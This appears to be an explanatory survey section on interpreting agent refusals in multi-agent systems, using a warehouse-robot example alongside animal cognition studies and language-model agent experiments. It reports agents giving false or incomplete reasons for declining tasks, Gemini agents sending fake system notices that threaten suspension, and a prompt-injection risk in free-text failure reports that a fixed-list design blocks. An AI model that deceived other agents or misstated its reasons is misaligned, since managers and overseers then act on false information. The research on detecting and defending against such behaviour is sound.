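Simpler methods are still in use. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a negotiating agent that keeps a frequency-based model of its partner's preferences and updates it with every bid it receives. A supervisor could likewise count how often R1 accepts scanning jobs and how often it accepts lifting jobs. Counting takes little computation, but it requires many answers from R1. Baarslag and colleagues note that programs may exchange thousands of bids in under a minute, whereas R1 might receive a dozen offers in a day.

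With a long enough record, the supervisor could also estimate how long R1's refusals usually last. Kernel density estimation, one technique in the survey, replaces each past observation with a small curve and adds the curves together to give a probability distribution. The distribution of times between R1's refusals and its next acceptance might have one peak at about ten minutes, suggesting busy periods, and another at about half an hour, suggesting recharging. If R1 then refused a task without giving a reason and was still refusing 20 minutes later, that would suggest it was recharging.

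### What a worker does when it declines

The supervisor may also see what R1 does before and after it declines. To test whether observers use this kind of evidence, psychologists have compared their reactions to a person who won't hand something over and a person who can't. The observer gets nothing in either case, so any difference in its reaction must come from how the person behaved.

Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Unwilling versus unable*, tested infants with a woman who handed them toys. Sometimes she was unwilling to give a toy and, for example, teased the child with it or played with it herself. At other times she was unable to, for example because she accidentally dropped it. Infants aged 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was unwilling, reaching for the toy or looking away more. Six-month-olds showed no evidence of a difference.

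Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, ran a similar experiment with chimpanzees. According to a summary in *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023), a person gave twelve zoo chimpanzees fruit through a small hole in a plastic panel. In some trials the person teased them by offering the fruit and pulling it back, and in others the person dropped it clumsily or couldn't get it through the hole. Call, Hare and colleagues reported that the chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left earlier when the person was unwilling rather than unable.

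Each measure distinguished the unwilling person from only one of the two unable ones. The chimpanzees begged and made assertive gestures more often when the person teased them than when something blocked the fruit, but the frequency did not differ significantly between teasing and clumsiness. They left sooner after teasing than after clumsiness, but not significantly sooner than when the fruit was blocked.

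Later researchers found that other species also react differently to unwilling and unable people, though often in small samples, such as six capuchin monkeys and three grey parrots. A study of 15 Tonkean macaques needed a new analysis because of statistical errors. According to *Correction* (Canteloup and Meunier, 2019), the macaques tried to grab the food more often when the person was unwilling and begged more often when she was unable. The chimpanzees had begged more when the person was unwilling than when the fruit was blocked, so begging doesn't mean the same thing in every species.

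The most careful replication has been with dogs. In Schünemann, Keller and colleagues' *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (2021), 51 dogs could walk around a barrier to the experimenter, and they did so sooner when she was unable to give them food than when she was unwilling. Völter and colleagues point out that the dogs may instead have been responding to the dropped food on the floor, where dogs often get to eat it, or to what the experimenter said, which was "oops!" when she was clumsy and "ha-ha!" when she teased.

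Völter and colleagues removed both cues. The experimenter stayed silent, and any food she dropped rolled down a ramp out of the dog's reach. Each of 48 dogs had four 30-second trials of teasing, four of clumsiness and four with a blocked hole. The dogs spent more time away from the experimenter, and more time sitting or lying down, when she teased them than when she was clumsy. A second experiment with another 48 dogs gave the same result. However, the dogs in the first experiment spent the most time away when the hole was blocked, although the experimenter was then willing to feed them. They may have been looking for another way to reach the food, since they also spent more time at the wire fence beside her.

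In the second experiment, one person teased the dogs and another was clumsy, and the dogs could then choose between them. Only 47 per cent of the dogs went first to the clumsy person, and the dogs chose the bowl she pointed to in 46 per cent of trials. Neither figure differs significantly from chance. If the dogs had learned that one person was unwilling to feed them, they didn't use that knowledge in the new situation. Völter and colleagues suggest that the training may have been too short, or that some dogs approached the teasing person to appease her.

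Researchers disagree about what these reactions mean. The animals may understand what a person intends, or they may have learned that a person who snatches food away rarely gives it back. Call and Tomasello (2008) describe the older view that chimpanzees predict actions from past experience without understanding the goals behind them, and note that some evidence did not fit it. Völter and colleagues conclude only that dogs act as if they understood certain intentions.

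The supervisor can use R1's conduct without settling this dispute, because it only needs to know that R1 tends to behave differently for different reasons. Suppose R1 drives to the entrance of aisle 4, stops there and then declines the crate. From past incidents, the supervisor estimates that R1 does this in 80 per cent of refusals caused by a hazard, 20 per cent of those caused by its gripper, and 5 per cent of those caused by a busy period or a low battery. Before the supervisor makes a second offer, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a hazard from 0.1 to 0.43, which is also the probability that the gripper is the cause.

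Watching what an agent does can also distinguish between reasons that offering it tasks cannot. R1 would give the same answers all morning whether it was busy until 10:20 or charging until then, but it would be moving around the warehouse in the first case and standing at the charger in the second.

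## Whether the reason an agent states is the real one

The supervisor could skip most of this inference if R1 gave a true and specific reason. "Unable to comply" may be true, but it doesn't help the supervisor decide whether to wait or send R2. A specific but false reason can be worse than none, because the supervisor will act on it. If R1 reports a hazard in aisle 4 when its gripper is faulty, the supervisor will keep all three robots out of a safe aisle.

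A stated reason can be wrong because of any of these faults:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | The worker is mistaken about its own ability | R1 reports a faulty gripper because a sensor is broken, but the gripper works |
| False excuse | The worker hides the real reason because it would bring more work or an override | R1 is free but reports a faulty gripper to avoid a slow job |
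| Stock phrase | The worker's wording has no connection with what produced the refusal | R1's software reports "low battery" whenever it declines anything |

An agent that shares the supervisor's goal has less motive to give a false reason for refusing. If R1 and the supervisor both want the crate moved, a false reason only delays the move by sending the supervisor to fix the wrong problem. But R1 can share the goal and still be wrong about the state of its own gripper, or give a stock phrase that doesn't reflect the real obstacle. FIPA's assumption that senders are sincere has a similar limit, because a sincere agent can be mistaken.

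Even agents in a cooperative team can have reasons to give false excuses. Suppose R1 thinks its scanning is more urgent than lifting the crate. Slavkovik and colleagues' rules let a user in an emergency override a refusal based on inefficiency, but not one based on infeasibility. R1 could therefore keep scanning by claiming that it can't lift the crate. R1 would also have a reason to avoid slow jobs if a company rated each robot by the number of jobs it finished.

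### How well agents rate their own ability

Ma, Shukla and colleagues measured misjudgement directly in *EAIR* (2026), a study of how teams of language-model agents fail at office work. In one test, agents bid to review a software contract. Bidding differs from refusing but raises a similar problem, because an agent can overrate itself and accept work it should decline, or underrate itself and decline work it could do.

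In each run, a manager agent received bids from a legal reviewer, a commercial reviewer and a generalist, and chose one. All the agents in a run used the same model. The contract contained three planted defects. The most important was a clause on where data could be stored. It broke a company policy that only the legal reviewer could look up.

To measure ability, Ma and colleagues also had each reviewer examine the contract alone, in 90 reviews across ten models. They converted self-ratings of low, medium and high into 0.33, 0.66 and 1, then subtracted the reviewer's average score when working alone. The commercial reviewer overrated itself the most, by 0.148 on average. The generalist's average gap was −0.001.

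The manager nevertheless passed over the legal reviewer in 149 of 240 runs (62 per cent). It gave 57 per cent of the jobs to the generalist, which caught the data clause in 35 per cent of its reviews, compared with 84 per cent for the legal reviewer.

Overclaiming can't explain most of this misrouting, because the reviewer that overclaimed the most received only about 5 per cent of the jobs. The generalist's ratings were about right as an average over three defects, but a manager can't tell from an average that a reviewer lacks the tool for the one defect that matters. The manager would learn more from "I can't look up the storage policy" than from an accurate overall rating.

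The test also favoured the generalist. The manager's instructions stressed a 12-hour deadline and mentioned that the generalist had written twelve well-reviewed contract summaries. The legal reviewer's instructions pushed it to hedge, quote an estimate of several days and mention a backlog. The 62 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how often ordinary companies would misroute such work. Of the changes Ma and colleagues tried, removing the manager's time pressure gave the largest combined improvement in routing and detecting the clause.

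### Reasons for keeping a shared resource

A reason can also be true without explaining the refusal. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether language-model agents would give up resources to help one another. In one test, two agents share a cluster with two graphics processors. The first has already queued six jobs of about 18 minutes each, which fill the reservation. The second has six jobs of about three minutes each and will finish none of them unless the first gives up a place. The agents' instructions don't tell them to share or to compete.

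Cassel and colleagues paired five models in every combination and ran each pair 20 times. In the 454 valid runs, the first agent gave up 21.9 per cent of its jobs on average. Grok 4.3 gave up the most (33.9 per cent) and Gemini 3.1 Pro the least (16.4 per cent). These figures aren't refusal rates, because an agent could give up some jobs and keep others, and the second agent didn't always ask. Grok, for example, asked in only 23 per cent of its runs in that role.

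Agents that kept their places gave different reasons. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned that the scheduler had allocated the processors fairly, in order of submission. Kimi K3 told its partner that it took instructions only from its own task, and that the partner should raise the problem with whoever had sized the reservation. Kimi's reason is more useful to a manager because it identifies someone who could remove the obstacle.

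The researchers also ran two similar tests with other resources. Agents gave away some software-testing capacity in 403 of 500 sessions, but gave enough of a purchasing budget to cover their partner's list in only 59 of 489. In the purchasing test, the instructions told each agent to complete its assigned purchases, so an agent that shared would leave part of its job undone.

To find out what influenced Claude in the purchasing test, Cassel and colleagues varied the model name Claude saw for its partner independently of the partner's actual model. The table shows how often Claude gave up the money, with 80 sessions in each cell.

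| Partner's actual model | Shown to Claude as Claude Opus 4.8 | Shown to Claude as GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

Overall, Claude yielded in 55.0 per cent of sessions when its partner was labelled Claude and in 20.6 per cent when its partner was labelled GPT. The partner's actual model made almost no difference.

Claude rarely cited its partner's name as the reason for keeping the money. When the partner had another model's name and Claude kept the money, it usually said it needed to focus on its own task. Claude did have a task, but it had the same one when its partner was called Claude, and then it gave the money away more often than not, so the task can't account for the difference. A manager that believed the explanation might lighten Claude's workload and still get a refusal.

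This doesn't show that Claude was hiding its real reason. In another 40 sessions between two Claude agents, the researchers obtained summaries of Claude's reasoning. The summaries mentioned the partner's identity in 20 sessions, and in 10 of them a judge model found that Claude had said the identity influenced its decision. All ten statements favoured giving. Claude may not have been able to report the influence in the other sessions, or the summaries may have left it out.

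The clearest deception came from agents trying to get something from another agent. In the cluster test, Gemini agents waiting for a place sent ten messages posing as system notices, including one that threatened the other agent with account suspension unless it cancelled its jobs. These were false requests rather than false refusals, but they suggest that managers shouldn't count on honesty when one agent can gain at another's expense.

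A worker's motive to misstate its reason for declining a task also depends on how its manager treats refusals. Cassel and colleagues cite a benchmark, *Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management*, which measures how far a manager model will go to coerce an agent that refuses a task. A worker that expects to be coerced if it refuses has a reason to claim that it is unable to do the task.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

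An agent's real reason for declining a task affects whether reassigning it will work, even when nobody is trying to deceive. If the agent can't open a spreadsheet, another agent with the right software can take over, but if it declines because the spreadsheet contains private medical records, an agent with the same rules will probably decline too.

In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) classified refusals by whether the model can't do a task or shouldn't do it. "Cannot" refusals include those caused by missing information or by a type of input the model can't handle. "Should not" refusals concern matters such as safety and privacy. The researchers divided refusals into 16 categories and labelled more than 8,600 examples from public datasets used to train language models.

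Models learn how to refuse from such examples. If the examples use "I'm sorry, but I can't" for both kinds of refusal, a model may learn the phrase without learning to distinguish the causes. A refusal can also belong to several of the categories, so a manager who removes one obstacle may still get a refusal.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts each. It recorded whether each refusal called the request wrong, cited the model's rules or its provider's policy, claimed a lack of ability, or gave no substantive reason. Most of the models justified their refusals with a "should not" reason, calling the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. A language model classified the refusals, and its labels matched human labels in 72 of the 77 refusals checked.

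A manager can easily misread a refusal that gives no reason. Under Li and colleagues' definitions, "I can't help with that" would probably count as giving no reason, since the model doesn't say it lacks a tool or skill. A simple program that searches for "can't" would record the refusal as an inability and look for a more capable agent. It should record the reason as unknown.

The study covers only models' outputs. A model that cites its provider's policy may have declined because of its training on harmful requests, without consulting any policy. To test whether the stated reason is the real one, researchers have to intervene in what the model reads or computes.

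### Whether an explanation reflects the cause

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can affect whether they refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), researchers cut off a model's written reasoning after each sentence and had the model continue from that point ten times. A change in how often the completions end in refusal shows roughly where the decision forms. If refusals jump after a sentence about privacy, for example, that sentence probably affected the decision.

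The researchers applied the method to prompts that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on what it had written in its reasoning. The method therefore can't show that reasoning drives refusals the model would make every time. A sentence in the reasoning can also affect the decision without appearing in the final explanation, which may be all that the manager receives.

The opening words of a refusal may have even less to do with a specific obstacle. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines small models that should decline questions they can't answer correctly. Changing the internal activity of two models along a single direction made them begin with a typical refusal phrase every time. In one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, only about a third of these openings became full refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer. The same direction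 was also associated with apologies, official language and hedging.

The researchers could make these models produce the language of refusal without giving them any new reason to refuse. Ordinary refusals may arise differently, and larger models may behave differently. Still, the experiment gives a manager good reason to read past the first sentence of an agent's reply and check whether the agent did the task anyway.

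### Checking a stated reason

The quickest check is to compare the stated reason with a log. If R1 reports a low battery, the supervisor can look at the charger's last reading. In Cassel and colleagues' cluster test, one Kimi agent checked its partner's made-up stories about broken machines against the scheduler and refused to give up its jobs. When a machine really did fail, the scheduler reported it, and Kimi recognised that the failure was genuine.

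The worker shouldn't be able to edit the log. Agents in the cluster test couldn't alter each other's jobs, but they could rewrite their own, so Cassel and colleagues compared the number of completed jobs with a separate record of the scheduler's activity. Based on this and a second check, they discarded 46 of the 500 runs.

The manager should also compare the reason with the worker's instructions. In the software-testing study, one Claude agent cited a "mandate" to clear its own backlog, but its instructions contained no such mandate. Checking the arithmetic can reveal other mistakes. In the purchasing test, a Claude agent at first kept its money because it thought that sharing would leave it unable to buy the first-aid supplies. Its partner could correct it only because it had given this specific reason. The partner showed that the agent could give up the desk chairs instead, and the agent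 admitted its mistake and sent the money.

A supervisor can also check a stated reason against the tasks the agent accepts later. If R1 reports a faulty gripper at 10:00 and lifts a box at 10:05 without a repair, the report was probably wrong. The supervisor should wait until R1 has finished the lift before judging the report, because a robot that misjudges its ability may accept a job and then fail.

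Over many refusals, the pattern of contradictions can suggest which fault is responsible. If R1 reports a gripper failure only when the job is slow, it may be making excuses. If its reports are wrong equally often for every kind of lifting job, a bad sensor is more likely. If R1 gives the same reason for declining lifting, scanning and recharging, the reason may be a stock phrase. The supervisor has to keep offering R1 an occasional light lifting job to see such contradictions.

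The manager can also compare the worker with similar agents. If R1 reports a hazard in aisle 4 and R2 sees none from the entrance, the supervisor should have somebody inspect the aisle. With language models, the manager can give copies of the same agent requests that differ in one detail, as Cassel and colleagues did with the partner's name. If the refusal rate changes but the stated reason doesn't, the reason is incomplete.

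Such a comparison needs many runs. At the rates in the purchasing test, Claude would give to a partner named Claude and refuse one named GPT in only about 44 per cent of pairs of independent runs. If robots R1 and R2 use the same faulty software to detect oil, their agreement is weak evidence, so the supervisor would do better to ask a robot with a different sensor.

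## Negotiation and fixed accept-or-refuse protocols

Most of these checks happen after R1 has declined and the exchange has ended. Some protocols would instead let the supervisor reply to the refusal, for example by asking R1 where it saw the hazard or by suggesting a later time.

In a fixed acceptance protocol, a worker can only accept or refuse an offer, and a refusal ends the exchange about that offer. FIPA's request protocol, Smith's directed award, and task submission in A2A all work this way. In a negotiation, the parties can change the terms of an offer, or each other's view of it, before they agree. After a refusal, the manager can make a counter-offer, ask about the reason, or argue that the reason is wrong.

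The standards use "negotiation" more loosely. In FIPA's contract net specification, the manager continues "negotiations" with the workers that submitted proposals. But the manager can only accept or reject each proposal, so a worker that has bid is in much the same position as one that has received a request.

### Why the two approaches differ

The two approaches come from research on different problems. Smith's contract net divides work among processors that belong to one system. A node may refuse a task because it lacks a sensor, and argument can't change that. Research on negotiation assumes that agents have their own aims. Sierra, Jennings and colleagues (1997), in *A framework for argumentation-based negotiation*, consider settings where agents can't count on one another's cooperation and have to persuade others that cooperating is worthwhile. An agent in such a setting refuses because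 of what it wants and believes, both of which may change during the conversation.

Robots that share a goal can also have something to negotiate about. Two managers may want R1's next 20 minutes, and the robots know different things. In *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, Parsons, Sierra and Jennings describe three uses of negotiation, of which only the first requires a conflict of aims: resolving conflicting objectives, correcting agents' wrong assumptions about each other's view of the world, and coordinating a joint approach to a task.

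### Counting messages for the crate

Suppose the supervisor offers R1 the crate at 10:00. R1 is busy until 10:20 and needs another five minutes to reach aisle 4, so it could start lifting at 10:25. Under a fixed protocol, R1 refuses and the supervisor offers the crate to R2, which accepts. If R1 and the supervisor can negotiate, R1 replies with a counter-offer to start lifting at 10:25, and the supervisor accepts.

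The table counts the messages until a robot has agreed to do the job. Reporting that the job is done takes one more message in each case.

| Exchange | Messages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, then R2 | Offer to R1, refusal, offer to R2, acceptance | 4 |
| Fixed, then R1 again | Offer, refusal with the reason "busy until 10:20", offer for 10:25, acceptance | 4 |
| Negotiation with a counter-offer | Offer, counter-offer for 10:25, acceptance | 3 |
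| Negotiation with a question | Offer, refusal, question, reason, offer for 10:25, acceptance | 6 |

Negotiation therefore doesn't always take more messages than the fixed protocol. A counter-offer saves one message because R1 combines its refusal with a new offer, while asking for the reason adds two. The fixed protocol needs two more messages for each further robot that refuses, so if R2 also declines and R3 accepts, the total is six.

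A fixed protocol can come close to a negotiation if refusals include reasons. The supervisor starts a second exchange with R1, and they reach the same agreement. However, the supervisor has to work out the new terms itself. It knows when R1 will be free, but it may not know that R1 needs five minutes to reach the aisle. R1 would refuse an offer for 10:20 as well. R1 has this information, so it is better placed to suggest a time.

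How good a 10:25 start is depends more on where the robots are than on the number of messages. If R2 is next to aisle 4, it can start 25 minutes earlier than R1. If R2 needs half an hour to get there, R1 can start five minutes sooner and leave R2 free for other work. A supervisor that receives a bare refusal and turns to R2 can't make this comparison, because it never learns that R1 could start at 10:25.

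### Negotiating with arguments

Researchers usually divide automated negotiation into three approaches. Game-theoretic work analyses which agreements rational agents would reach, and heuristic work gives agents practical rules for making offers and concessions. Argumentation-based negotiation lets agents exchange reasons as well as offers. In Sierra and colleagues' framework, agents back their proposals with arguments for accepting them, which can change what the other agent believes or wants.

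Prakken (1998), in *A Model of Negotiation as Argumentation*, explains where argument comes into Parsons and colleagues' model. Each agent reasons through arguments internally to generate a proposal, and agents then argue with one another to evaluate it. For the crate, this might work as follows:

1. The supervisor knows that the crate is blocking the loading bay and that R1 is the nearest robot. It concludes that R1 should lift the crate now, and it sends R1 this proposal with both facts.
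2. R1 has a scanning job due at 10:20 and can't scan and lift at the same time. It concludes that it should decline, and gives the deadline as its reason.
3. The supervisor knows that another manager has moved the scanning deadline to 11:00, and sends R1 the new schedule.
4. R1 no longer has a reason to decline, so it accepts and lifts the crate at once.

If the deadline hadn't moved, the supervisor could have used R1's reason to choose a better offer, such as 10:25. Van Veenen and Prakken, in *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, say that a stated reason may make a negotiation more efficient, because the other agent can take it into account in its next offer. They add that letting agents dispute reasons may improve the negotiation's quality, because agents can then correct flawed ones.

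Recent work with language models offers some evidence for both benefits. In Cassel and colleagues' purchasing test, the Claude agent that was mistaken about its first-aid supplies first refused to send the money, and sent it only because its partner could dispute its reason. Under a fixed protocol, the mistaken refusal would have stood. Konishi and colleagues found a gain from adding remarks to offers, but the remarks were about preferences in general, so this is only indirect evidence about refusals.

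Arguments can also change an agent's incentives. In *Reaching Agreements through Argumentation*, Kraus, Sycara and Evanchik (1998) took categories of argument from human negotiation and used logic to specify how an agent forms and evaluates them. They also built a general negotiating agent that let users try different methods of arguing without a central coordinator. One familiar kind of argument is a promise of future reward. If another company's robot preferred its own work, the supervisor could offer to have R3 help that company in the afternoon.

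Arguing is most useful when a worker's refusal depends on a mistaken belief, a preference or a detail of the offer, such as its timing. A promise might persuade a robot that is unwilling to do the task. If the robot is right that it can't do the task at all, for example because its gripper is faulty, further messages are useful only if the manager learns something useful about other workers from them.

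### When a question is worth asking

A manager can calculate the value of asking why an agent refused in the same way it calculates the value of a diagnostic offer. Suppose R1 would answer truthfully, each job is again worth 6, and a declined offer loses 1.

If R2 can't detect oil, the answer is worth 5.4 for the crate, the same as the answer to the diagnostic carrying job. Asking also avoids the risk of R1 having to carry a box nobody needed moved.

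If R2 can see the oil and turn back, the answer still adds only 0.1 to the decision about the crate. It also saves the supervisor from offering R1 a scanning job that R1 would decline, which is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, for a total of 0.6. Asking takes about as long as a declined offer, a loss the supervisor values at 1. The supervisor should therefore skip the question, offer R1 the scanning job and send R2 to the crate.

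Arguing also creates a risk that one agent may talk another out of a correct refusal. A worker that can only accept or refuse doesn't have to judge messages like the Gemini agents' fake system notices. A designer could limit the risk by deciding which reasons are open to argument. For example, the supervisor might be allowed to dispute R1's schedule freely, but a hazard only with a new sensor reading.

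### What a fixed protocol guarantees

A fixed protocol keeps the exchange short. In FIPA's contract net, a successful exchange with one worker has four messages: the call for proposals, the proposal, the acceptance and the report that the task is done. Flores and Kremer, in *A Principled Modular Approach to Construct Flexible Conversation Protocols*, count only four possible sequences, leaving aside exceptions such as cancellation:

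- The worker refuses.
- The worker proposes, and the manager rejects the proposal.
- The manager accepts, and the worker fails.
- The manager accepts, and the worker succeeds.

A developer can test all four sequences by hand, and having so few also makes it easier to prove that the protocol can't get stuck. In *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol*, Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings (2004) point out that an earlier diagram of the contract net allowed it to get stuck. If every worker refused, the manager could neither finish nor issue a revised call, because both steps required at least one proposal. In their corrected version, the protocol closes if the manager has received only refusals by the deadline.

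Paurobally and colleagues specified what must be true before an agent sends each message and what the receiver believes afterwards. They followed every path through the protocol and showed that each message leaves the agents in a state where the next one is possible, so every path reaches a closed state. When a worker has carried out an accepted proposal, the worker and the manager also end up with the same belief about whether the task is done.

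The proof assumes that agents are sincere, trust one another and always reply, and that messages arrive. It covers only one round. The manager can issue the call again once the protocol has closed, and the proof doesn't limit how often. If every robot keeps refusing, each round will end properly, but no robot will move the crate.

Designers may also want to check other properties, such as whether a manager ever gives one task to two workers. *Verification of Relational Multiagent Systems with Data Types* proves that a computer can check a large class of such properties if there is a limit on how much data each agent stores at any one time. The paper models each agent as a database with rules for sending messages and updating records, and uses the contract net as an example.

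The result covers agents that compare prices or times, so a rule can use the fact that 10:25 is later than 10:20. But if rules can also state that one number is exactly one more than another, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

The printed contract net rules show why such a check is useful. One rule should mark a task as "done" after a success, and another should return it to "todo" after a failure, but both respond to the success message. Checking whether a task could ever be "done" and "todo" at once would reveal the mistake.

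Some negotiations could meet the same conditions. If each agent stored only the latest few offers, its database would stay within a limit however long the bargaining lasted. Negotiation can therefore be verified in some cases, but a fixed protocol is easier to verify.

### What a fixed protocol leaves out

Critics of fixed protocols can reply that these guarantees come from leaving out information that a refusal could include. Paurobally and colleagues found FIPA's formal definition of *refuse* obscure and replaced it with a simpler one, in which the manager learns only that the worker doesn't intend to do the task. An unwilling worker can now refuse sincerely, but the definition no longer includes a reason, so the manager can't tell a busy robot from a broken one.

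The contract net model in *Verification of Relational Multiagent Systems with Data Types* has no refusal message. The manager lists the agents it has contacted about each task and never contacts them about that task again. No rule removes an agent from the list, even after a failure returns the task to "todo". If the supervisor contacted R1 at 10:00 while R1 was busy, it could not contact R1 about the same task at 10:25, although R1 could still send a late bid.

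A supervisor using a fixed protocol could instead store R1's reason and use it to plan the next offer. FIPA requires agents to label every message with a conversation identifier, partly so that they can reason about past conversations. But R1 still has no obligation to the supervisor between the two exchanges, so it may have promised 10:25 to another manager by the time the supervisor offers it the crate for that time.

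Fixed sequences can also forbid harmless behaviour. Chopra and Singh describe a protocol in which a merchant ships goods and the customer then pays. A customer who pays first violates the protocol, though the merchant has no reason to object. A designer can change the protocol to allow payment first, but each such addition makes it harder to understand and maintain. Checking that agents comply with a fixed sequence is easy, but in Chopra and Singh's view, the agents lose flexibility in exchange.

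### Revised calls and open tasks

Some protocols allow limited bargaining. In FIPA's iterated contract net, the manager can respond to the first proposals by revising its call and asking some of the bidders for better ones, while rejecting the others. The rounds continue until the manager accepts one or more proposals, rejects them all without issuing another call, or receives only refusals.

The revised call goes only to workers that submitted a proposal. Suppose the supervisor asks for the crate to be moved by 10:10. R1 refuses because it is busy, and R2 proposes to do it. If the supervisor then extends the deadline to 10:40, R2 receives the new call but R1 doesn't, even though the extension matters only to R1. To tell R1 about the new deadline, the supervisor would have to start a new contract net.

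R1 can avoid this by proposing instead of refusing. FIPA lets a worker include its own conditions in a proposal, such as the price or when it will do the task. R1 could propose 10:25, and the supervisor could accept the proposal or include R1 in the next round. Under this protocol, a worker should refuse only if no change to the call would make the task possible.

An A2A worker can do something similar by moving a task to *input required* instead of *rejected*. R1 could ask whether 10:25 was acceptable, and start the job then if the supervisor agreed. The task would stay open, so the supervisor wouldn't need to create another. But A2A has no standard format for counter-offers, so a supervisor that isn't a language model would recognise R1's question only if the designers had agreed on its form.

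### Conversation rules based on commitments

Flores and Kremer build counter-offers into the protocol. An agent can propose that somebody take on or end a commitment, and either agent can then reject the proposal or replace it with a counterproposal. Only the agent that receives a proposal can accept it. Four rules determine what happens:

1. An agent that receives a proposal must reply to it.
2. A reply ends that obligation.
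3. If the receiver accepts in time, both agents record the change to the commitment.
4. Once an agent has taken on a commitment, somebody, usually that agent, must later propose to end it.

In the crate example, the supervisor proposes that R1 commit to lifting the crate now. R1 must reply, and it counters with a commitment to lift it at 10:25. The counterproposal is also a proposal, so the supervisor must reply, and it accepts. After lifting the crate, R1 proposes to end the commitment, and the supervisor confirms that the job is done. The exchange takes five messages.

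Flores and Kremer measure flexibility by counting the possible message sequences. Their version of the contract net has four proposals in a row, all of which must be accepted for the exchange to succeed.

| Protocol | Successful sequences | All sequences |
|---|---|---|
| FIPA contract net | 1 | 4 |
| Flores and Kremer, no counterproposals | 8 | 68 |
| Flores and Kremer, one counterproposal for each proposal | 375 | 1,935 |

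These figures exaggerate the difference. If *A* is the number of ways in which a proposal can end in acceptance, the number of successful sequences is:

```
((3A + 1) / 2)³ × A
```

Without counterproposals, *A* is 1, which gives 2³ × 1 = 8 sequences. The factor of 2 arises because an agent can send an acceptance and its next proposal together or separately, so all eight sequences lead to the same agreement. With one counterproposal, *A* is 3, because the receiver can accept directly, the proposer can accept the receiver's counterproposal, or the receiver can accept after the proposer changes its offer. This gives 5³ × 3 = 375 sequences, many of which involve different terms.

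A successful exchange takes at least five messages, compared with four under FIPA's contract net. Testing is a greater burden, because 1,935 sequences are too many to try by hand. Flores and Kremer suggest that software tools could use the rules to check a protocol before it runs. Their rules also suit mixed teams, because a simple agent that can't bargain is allowed to reject every counterproposal.

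Chopra and Singh use commitments that can include a condition. They write C(*x*, *y*, *r*, *u*) to mean that agent *x* is committed to agent *y* to bring about *u* if *r* holds. The agreement about the crate might be:

```
C(R1, supervisor, aisle 4 is clear, R1 has lifted the crate by 10:40)
```

If the aisle is clear, R1's commitment becomes unconditional, and R1 fulfils it by lifting the crate. The commitment doesn't fix a starting time, so R1 still keeps it if it finishes its current job early and lifts the crate at 10:15. A protocol that prescribed each step might treat the early start as a violation.

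In theory, agents using Flores and Kremer's rules could exchange counterproposals forever, so a designer who needs negotiations of predictable length should limit the number of counterproposals. In the warehouse, one might be enough. R1 could suggest 10:25, and if the supervisor rejected that time, the supervisor would turn to R2. The failed attempt with R1 would take three messages instead of the two in a fixed protocol.

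## Passing the task to another agent, and what to do when none is left

If R1 and the supervisor can't agree on terms, the supervisor will probably offer the crate to R2. This helps only if what stopped R1 won't also stop R2.

### Is the reason about the worker or the task?

A quick test of whether a refusal applies to other agents is to put another worker's name into the reason and check whether it is still true. R1's faulty gripper is a reason about the worker, so it rules out offering the task only to R1. R2's gripper may work, so R2 can try. Oil in aisle 4 is a reason about the task, and it rules out the same offer to every agent because the oil will still be there when R2 arrives.

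Moral objections usually concern the task itself. If an assistant declines to write phishing emails because they would defraud the recipients, the harm is the same whichever assistant writes them. The objection still applies when the manager asks another agent, even one with no rule against phishing.

Some objections, however, are personal. *A Task Allocation Framework for Human Multi-Robot Collaborative Settings* (Lippi, Di Lillo and Marino, 2022) describes a planner that divides work between people and robots and lets people name tasks they don't wish to do. The planner treats such a wish as a fixed constraint, extends it to similar tasks, and replans. A robot can take over the work, because one person's dislike of filling boxes is no reason for a robot not to fill them. Extending the wish to similar tasks avoids repeated questions, but it can exclude tasks the person would accept. Someone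 who declined to fill one box because it was on a high shelf might be happy to fill the next.

Other reasons depend on both the worker and the task. If R1 can lift 25 kilograms and the crate weighs 40, the supervisor should now require a robot that can lift at least 40. Offering the crate to another robot with a 25-kilogram limit would waste a message.

The failure conditions listed in Kaer, the planning system by Mallick and colleagues, largely fit this distinction. Switching to another agent is a suggested repair for seven of the 13, including a missing capability and a website that denies the agent access. It is not suggested for a missing input file or for requirements that no result can satisfy, since another agent would face the same problem.

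### Sending the reason along with the task

A manager that reassigns a declined task should also pass on the reason for the refusal. If the manager tells R2 that R1 reported oil near the crate, R2 can stop at the entrance and look, or decline without making the trip. If R1 gave up halfway, the manager should also tell R2 that the crate is no longer on its shelf.

In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a network of language-model agents that pass tasks to one another without a central manager. If an agent has some of the abilities a task still needs, it does its part and forwards the rest. If it has none, it forwards the task unchanged. The forwarded message includes the abilities the task requires, those already covered, the results accepted so far, and the agents that contributed.

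A malicious agent can use a free-text reason to give the planner instructions. For example, it might report that it failed and that the next agent must run a certain script. Kaer prevents this by giving the planner only the name of a condition from the fixed list. Mallick and colleagues compared this design with a version that passed on free-text reports, using 14 tasks in which something unexpected forces a change of plan.

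| Model | Tasks completed, fixed list | Tasks completed, free text | Attacks blocked, fixed list | Attacks blocked, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.3% | 74.3% | 92.3% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.7% | 60.0% | 88.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.4% | 51.4% | 79.9% | 72.3% |

The fixed list blocked more attacks with every model. Its effect on ordinary work is less clear, because each completion rate comes from only 70 runs, so a ten-point gap is a difference of seven runs. Free text helped when the planner needed a detail the list couldn't express, such as where the missing data was.

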